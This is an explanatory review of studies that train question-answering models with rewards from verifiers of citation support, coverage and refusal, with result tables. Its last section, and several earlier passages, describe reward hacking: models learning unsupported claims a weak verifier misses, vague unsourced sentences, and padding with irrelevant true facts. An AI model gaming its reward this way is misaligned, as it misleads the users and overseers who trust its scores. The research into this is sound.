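Training an answering model on a judge's verdicts should make its answers better supported, if a better judge of evidence leads to better answers. GopherCite trained its model on scores from a learned reward model. Later projects have turned separate judgments of support, coverage and refusal into rewards, which makes the effect of each easier to see. Support usually improved, but some models answered fewer questions, left out important points or got worse at other tasks.

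### From verdicts to a reward

A verifier judges one statement at a time, while reinforcement learning needs a single number for the whole answer. Developers typically get that number in four steps:

1. Split the answer into sentences or smaller claims, often with a language model.
2. Give the verifier each claim with the source it cites, or with search results if it cites none.
3. Combine the verdicts, for example by taking the share of claims that pass, or by giving 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.
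4. Add terms for what the verdicts leave out, such as whether the answer covers the important points and whether the model refuses when its sources contain no answer.

Checking every claim can be slow. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) cut the time from two minutes per answer to under five seconds by running the checks in parallel.

Most of the projects then use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. In these studies, the answering model writes 4 to 32 answers to each question. Training makes answers with above-average rewards for the group more likely and the others less likely, so only reward differences within the group affect training.

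Depending on how developers combine the verdicts, the reward can favour answers that contain very little. Suppose someone asks what causes jet lag and how to reduce it, and a travel guide gives five key points. A short answer has two sentences, both supported, and covers one point. A fuller answer has ten sentences and covers four points, but one sentence recommends a remedy that isn't in the guide. The table shows both answers' scores under simplified versions of rewards that researchers have used or proposed, assuming that a separate judge of overall quality prefers the fuller answer.

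| Reward | Short answer | Fuller answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if every sentence is supported, otherwise 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Share of sentences supported | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 if every sentence is supported + 0.4 × coverage + 0.1 if preferred | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| +0.2 for each supported sentence, −0.2 for each unsupported one | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| Supported sentences ÷ (all sentences + 1), + 0.1 if preferred | 0.67 | 0.92 |
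| Harmonic mean of share supported and coverage | 0.33 | 0.85 |

The short answer scores higher under the first three rewards, although most people would find the other more useful. Adding up points for each sentence puts the other answer ahead, but it also encourages a model to include any sentence with a better than even chance of passing. Chen and colleagues added 1 to the number of claims only to avoid dividing by zero. As a side effect, one supported claim scores 0.50 and ten score 0.91, so a very short answer can't get full marks.

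A reward based on the harmonic mean of support and coverage is low when either one is low. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes a reward of this type because an answer can cover every expected point and still contain a lot of poor material. Its precision measure counts only content that is both correct and necessary, so padding an answer with true but irrelevant facts lowers the score.

### An entailment model as the reward

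An earlier study, *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), comes closest to GopherCite's idea of learning from verification data. Its reward came from the TRUE verifier, which was trained partly on FEVER. The reward for each sentence was 0.2 if the verifier found that the cited passages supported it and −0.2 if not. The same values applied to each citation, depending on whether it helped support its sentence, and to each expected key fact, depending on whether the answer included it.

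The researchers first taught LLaMA-2-7B to imitate ChatGPT's cited answers. They then trained it further on about 3,000 questions from ELI5, ASQA (ambiguous questions that need long answers) and QAMPARI (questions whose answers are lists). They tried both reinforcement learning and a simpler method, in which the model wrote several candidates for each sentence, the researchers kept those with the highest rewards, and the model learned to imitate the resulting answers. They did not use ExpertQA, the set of experts' questions, in training. The table gives percentages.

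| Training | ELI5: sentences supported | ELI5: citations that help | ELI5: key claims covered | ExpertQA: sentences supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answers only | 49.7 | 45.7 | 12.0 | 51.3 |
| + reinforcement learning | 51.3 | 51.1 | 11.6 | 56.2 |
| + imitating the best candidates | 58.8 | 55.0 | 11.7 | 63.5 |
| + both | 60.9 | 60.2 | 11.5 | 66.1 |

The improvement carried over to ExpertQA, and most of it came from imitating the best candidates. The verifier's judgments therefore seem to have mattered more than the reinforcement learning. Cao and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating Design Choices in Verifiable Generation with Open-source Models*, also improved citations without reinforcement learning. They used the same verifier to label better and worse answers, then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization. Aly, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Generate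 Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models*, used a similar model to filter examples for ordinary fine-tuning.

Huang's results probably overstate how much support improved, because the main tests used the same verifier as the reward. That verifier is also much stricter than the experts on ExpertQA. A model can score well with such a verifier by staying close to the source's wording, and Huang and colleagues noticed that answers became more extractive. GopherCite's developers had added the FEVER data to encourage less extractive answers. A separate measure of factual accuracy on ExpertQA rose only from 83.5% to 83.8%.

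The researchers inspected 30 answers from the best model and, judging by the percentages they report, found 19 citation errors. In 12 of these, the model misinterpreted the passages it cited, either distorting one passage or combining several wrongly.

They also tested the imitation method with part of the reward left out. Without credit for key facts, coverage on ELI5 fell only from 11.9% to 11.2%, but the share of expected list items in QAMPARI answers fell from 17.5% to 12.6%. Without credit for citations, the share of supported sentences on ELI5 fell from 61% to 41%.

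### Learning when to refuse

Rewards can also teach a model to say when its sources don't contain an answer. Sim, Pala and colleagues did this in the second of two training stages in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025). The first stage used 300 questions that the retrieved documents could answer. A statement received 0.5 points for containing the expected answer. It received another 0.5 if an entailment model found that the cited documents supported it, and lost 0.5 if they didn't. The second stage used 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable from the documents, and gave an additional reward for refusing the unanswerable questions and attempting the rest.

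The main measure is the average of three F1 scores for correct answers, appropriate refusals and good citations. Across ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5, training raised this score by an average of 11.5 points for models that reason before answering and 7.0 points for models that answer directly. Training in both stages beat training in only the second stage in seven of nine comparisons, mainly because the models refused more appropriately.

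The averages hide large differences between models. The table shows how two models that answer directly scored after reinforcement learning, after imitating GPT-4's answers, and after both. Again, ExpertQA was not used in training.

| Model and training | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning | 68.8 | 44.0 | 54.7 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPT-4's answers | 70.3 | 60.8 | 43.0 | 53.4 |
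| Qwen3-8B, GPT-4's answers first, then reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 50.8 | 47.5 | 55.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 54.5 | 14.6 | 24.4 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4's answers | 67.0 | 58.1 | 44.1 | 52.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4's answers first, then reinforcement learning | 64.3 | 47.6 | 44.2 | 51.1 |

With Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning did better than imitation on the two sets that call for explanations and much worse on lists. After reinforcement learning, Llama answered every question, whether or not the documents contained the answer, and its ExpertQA score fell from 39.6 to 30.2.

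Even the successful models did not give more correct answers on ExpertQA. The reasoning version of Qwen3-8B improved from 42.2 to 52.6 overall, with large gains in refusals and citations, but its correctness score fell from 40.3 to 39.6. It answered 53% of the questions, down from 83%. The training was still valuable because it made the model more selective and better at citing sources.

The penalty for bad citations also affected refusals. Without it, a right answer with a wrong citation keeps its 0.5, so attempting an answer is less risky. When Sim and colleagues removed the penalty, the models answered almost everything, and Qwen3-8B's refusal score on QAMPARI dropped from 68 to 23. But the smaller Qwen3-4B did slightly better overall without the penalty.

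*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for an answer only if the model first judges correctly whether the evidence is sufficient. The model either quotes supporting sentences and answers, or declares the evidence insufficient. It gets 0.5 for following the format and another 1 for making the right choice. If it correctly chooses to quote evidence, it earns more based on how closely its quotation and answer match the wording that human annotators marked as correct. This reward needs no verifier, but it needs annotated evidence for every training question.

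With this training, Qwen3-4B recognised 75% of the unanswerable questions in QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, up from 42%. The share of answerable questions it answered correctly fell from 79% to 74%. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, overall accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.2%.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a model on HotpotQA after training it on a different dataset, and report an average loss of 2 points compared with training on HotpotQA itself. That loss is about as large as the gain from training on HotpotQA. Averaged over four ways of retrieving evidence, accuracy was 83.8% with training on HotpotQA, 81.2% with training on the other dataset and 81.7% with no training, only worked examples in the prompt. Training on the other dataset therefore did not improve overall accuracy on HotpotQA. The training also did not harm general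 knowledge, since scores on a selection of exam questions stayed the same or rose slightly.

### Support against coverage

*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of how the choice of reward affects answers, because Wang, Yang and colleagues changed only the reward. A language model labelled each sentence of an answer as supported, unsupported, contradicted or not needing a source. To measure coverage, the model also compared the answer with a list of key points that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash had helped write for that question. Half of the 4,000 training prompts were questions about a supplied document, and the other half were open requests from real users.

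The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, then for a Llama 8B model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The first three columns are from FACTS Grounding, which asks for long answers based on a supplied document, and their figures average two judges' verdicts. The last two columns cover tasks that were not part of the training. CL-bench tests whether models can use new information in a prompt, and the creative writing column gives how often a judge preferred the model's text to a fixed baseline's. All figures except the number of sentences are percentages.

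| Reward | Answers fully supported | Key points covered | Factual sentences per answer | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44 / 37 | 60 / 62 | 10 / 18 | 12.6 / 6.4 | 20.8 / 4.6 |
| Support only | 81 / 76 | 43 / 42 | 5 / 7 | 9.0 / 1.7 | 10.8 / 1.6 |
| Support, number of supported sentences, preference | 71 / 65 | 55 / 32 | 9 / 8 | 13.1 / 2.5 | 20.6 / 2.4 |
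| Support and coverage | 61 / 78 | 72 / 73 | 14 / 17 | 13.5 / 7.5 | 18.0 / 2.8 |
| Support, coverage, preference | 58 / 77 | 75 / 70 | 15 / 14 | 13.6 / 9.5 | 29.2 / 5.8 |
| Coverage only | 25 / 29 | 85 / 86 | 28 / 32 | 15.9 / 9.2 | 37.6 / 5.6 |

Rewarding support alone roughly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered about a third fewer key points and contained at most half as many factual sentences. Performance on the outside tasks also fell. In early runs, the Llama model's answers shrank so quickly that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones.

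Combining rewards for support, coverage and preference improved every measure of quality for both models. With the Llama model, the combined rewards produced as many fully supported answers as rewarding support alone, and the answers covered far more of the key points. Training for support therefore doesn't have to reduce coverage, at least when a document supplies the information.

Wang and colleagues call the combined reward soft because an answer with one unsupported sentence still gets some credit. However, the formula gives every fully supported answer at least 0.5 and every other answer at most 0.5, so an answer with an unsupported sentence can never score higher than a fully supported one, as in the jet lag example. The benefit probably comes from comparisons between answers that all pass or all fail the support check. A reward for support alone gives those answers the same score,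 while the combined reward gives the more complete ones a higher score.

The outside tasks somewhat favour coverage. CL-bench uses checklists that resemble the lists of key points, and creative writing seldom needs sources. Rewarding longer, more complete responses could raise both scores without making a model better at answering questions.

In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) also used a reward based on documents and found improvements outside the training material. They generated about 100,000 questions from scientific and technical reports and gave each question 5 to 10 weighted criteria for a good answer. Llama-3.1-8B saw only the question, while the judge, GPT-OSS-20B, also saw the source passage and the criteria. Training raised Llama's average score on new questions of this kind from 26% to 72%.

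| Outside test | Before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5 | 85.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.1 | 52.9 |
| GPQA Main (graduate-level science) | 25.2 | 33.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (its hardest questions) | 24.2 | 32.3 |

The two studies' findings are compatible because their rewards encourage different behaviour. A model rewarded only for support loses no reward by omitting a relevant fact, whereas a model rewarded for meeting criteria has to supply the relevant facts. Bhattarai's reward is therefore much like Wang's reward for coverage alone. Training with Wang's coverage reward also gave good results on outside tasks, but only about a quarter of the answers were fully supported. Bhattarai and colleagues don't report how many unsupported statements their model made, so it could have had the same problem.

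The science results also need some caution. The original model did no better than guessing on GPQA's four-option questions, so part of the gain could come from handling the format better. The improvement on GPQA Diamond amounts to 16 questions in a single training run. A better score on exam questions also isn't evidence that a model's explanations match their sources.

### How much verification data contributed

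These studies mostly show what happens when developers reward supported answers, regardless of the judge's training data. Only Huang's reward is known to have used a verifier trained on fact-checking data.

| Study | What judged support during training | What the judge learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | TRUE verifier | entailment and fact-checking data, including FEVER and VitaminC |
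| Sim and colleagues | an entailment model | not reported |
| Zhao and colleagues | word overlap with evidence marked by people | no training |
| Wang and colleagues | a prompted language model | general training |
| Bhattarai and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B, prompted | general training |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B, prompted and given search results | general training |

None of these studies trained the same answering model with two verifiers that differed only in their use of verification data. Huang's results show that a verifier trained partly on such data can improve citations, but a prompted model might have done as well. The other rewards also worked, which suggests that verification data aren't necessary, particularly now that general-purpose models can judge reasonably well whether evidence supports an answer.

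The benefit of reinforcement learning over fine-tuning varies between studies. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each method, using the same constructed questions and evidence. Fine-tuning reached 63% on QASPER and 68% on HotpotQA, while reinforcement learning reached 74% and 81%. The fine-tuned model did worse than the model before this training, perhaps because the fine-tuning examples contained answers without reasoning. In contrast, Huang and colleagues found that training a model to imitate the best candidates worked better than reinforcement learning.

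Zhao's experiments support one lesson from the FEVER conversion, that bad evidence should be hard to reject. In a simpler version of their training data, answerable questions came with only the correct evidence, and unanswerable questions came with randomly chosen distracting passages. The model's quotations overlapped with the correct evidence by 45% with this version, and by 70% when the researchers used passages from several search methods.

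### How models exploit a weak verifier

Reinforcement learning can train a model to repeat the kinds of unsupported claims that the verifier occasionally misses. Suppose a model writes eight answers, all with an unsupported claim, and the verifier accepts one because its claim borrows the source's wording. That answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The group's average is 0.125, so the accepted answer is 0.875 above it, and training makes similar answers more probable. As they become more common, the average reward rises even though the answers are no better supported.

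Wang and colleagues asked the Llama model for biographies without giving it any sources. Before training, neither judge found a single answer fully supported. After training that rewarded support, the number of supported sentences, and general preference, Gemini judged 16% of the answers fully supported and GPT-OSS judged 41% fully supported. Gemini counted an average of 4.6 factual sentences per answer, while GPT-OSS counted 2.6. The model may have learned to write vague sentences that one judge treated as needing no support.

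Chen and colleagues measured a clearer case, in which the claims passed the check but didn't answer the question. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write long factual answers, first rewarding only the share of claims that search results supported, then adding other terms to the reward. The table shows averages over six sets of questions, and its last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

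| Reward | Claims supported (%) | Supported claims per answer | Answer preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Support only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Support and number of supported claims | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Support and preference | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three, with a small weight on number | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, with a larger weight on number | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

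When the reward gave credit for both support and the number of supported claims, both measures reached high levels, but the answers became less useful. The model had learned to add true general facts that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes is, it replied that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

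Adding a reward for answers that a judge preferred to the original model's largely solved the problem, and it lowered support by less than two points compared with rewarding support alone. Chen and colleagues used different models to judge support and preference in training and in testing, so the improvement didn't come only from fitting the model to one judge. However, they had no human ratings, and the last row shows that even with the preference term, the model went back to padding its answers when they increased the credit for the number of supported claims.
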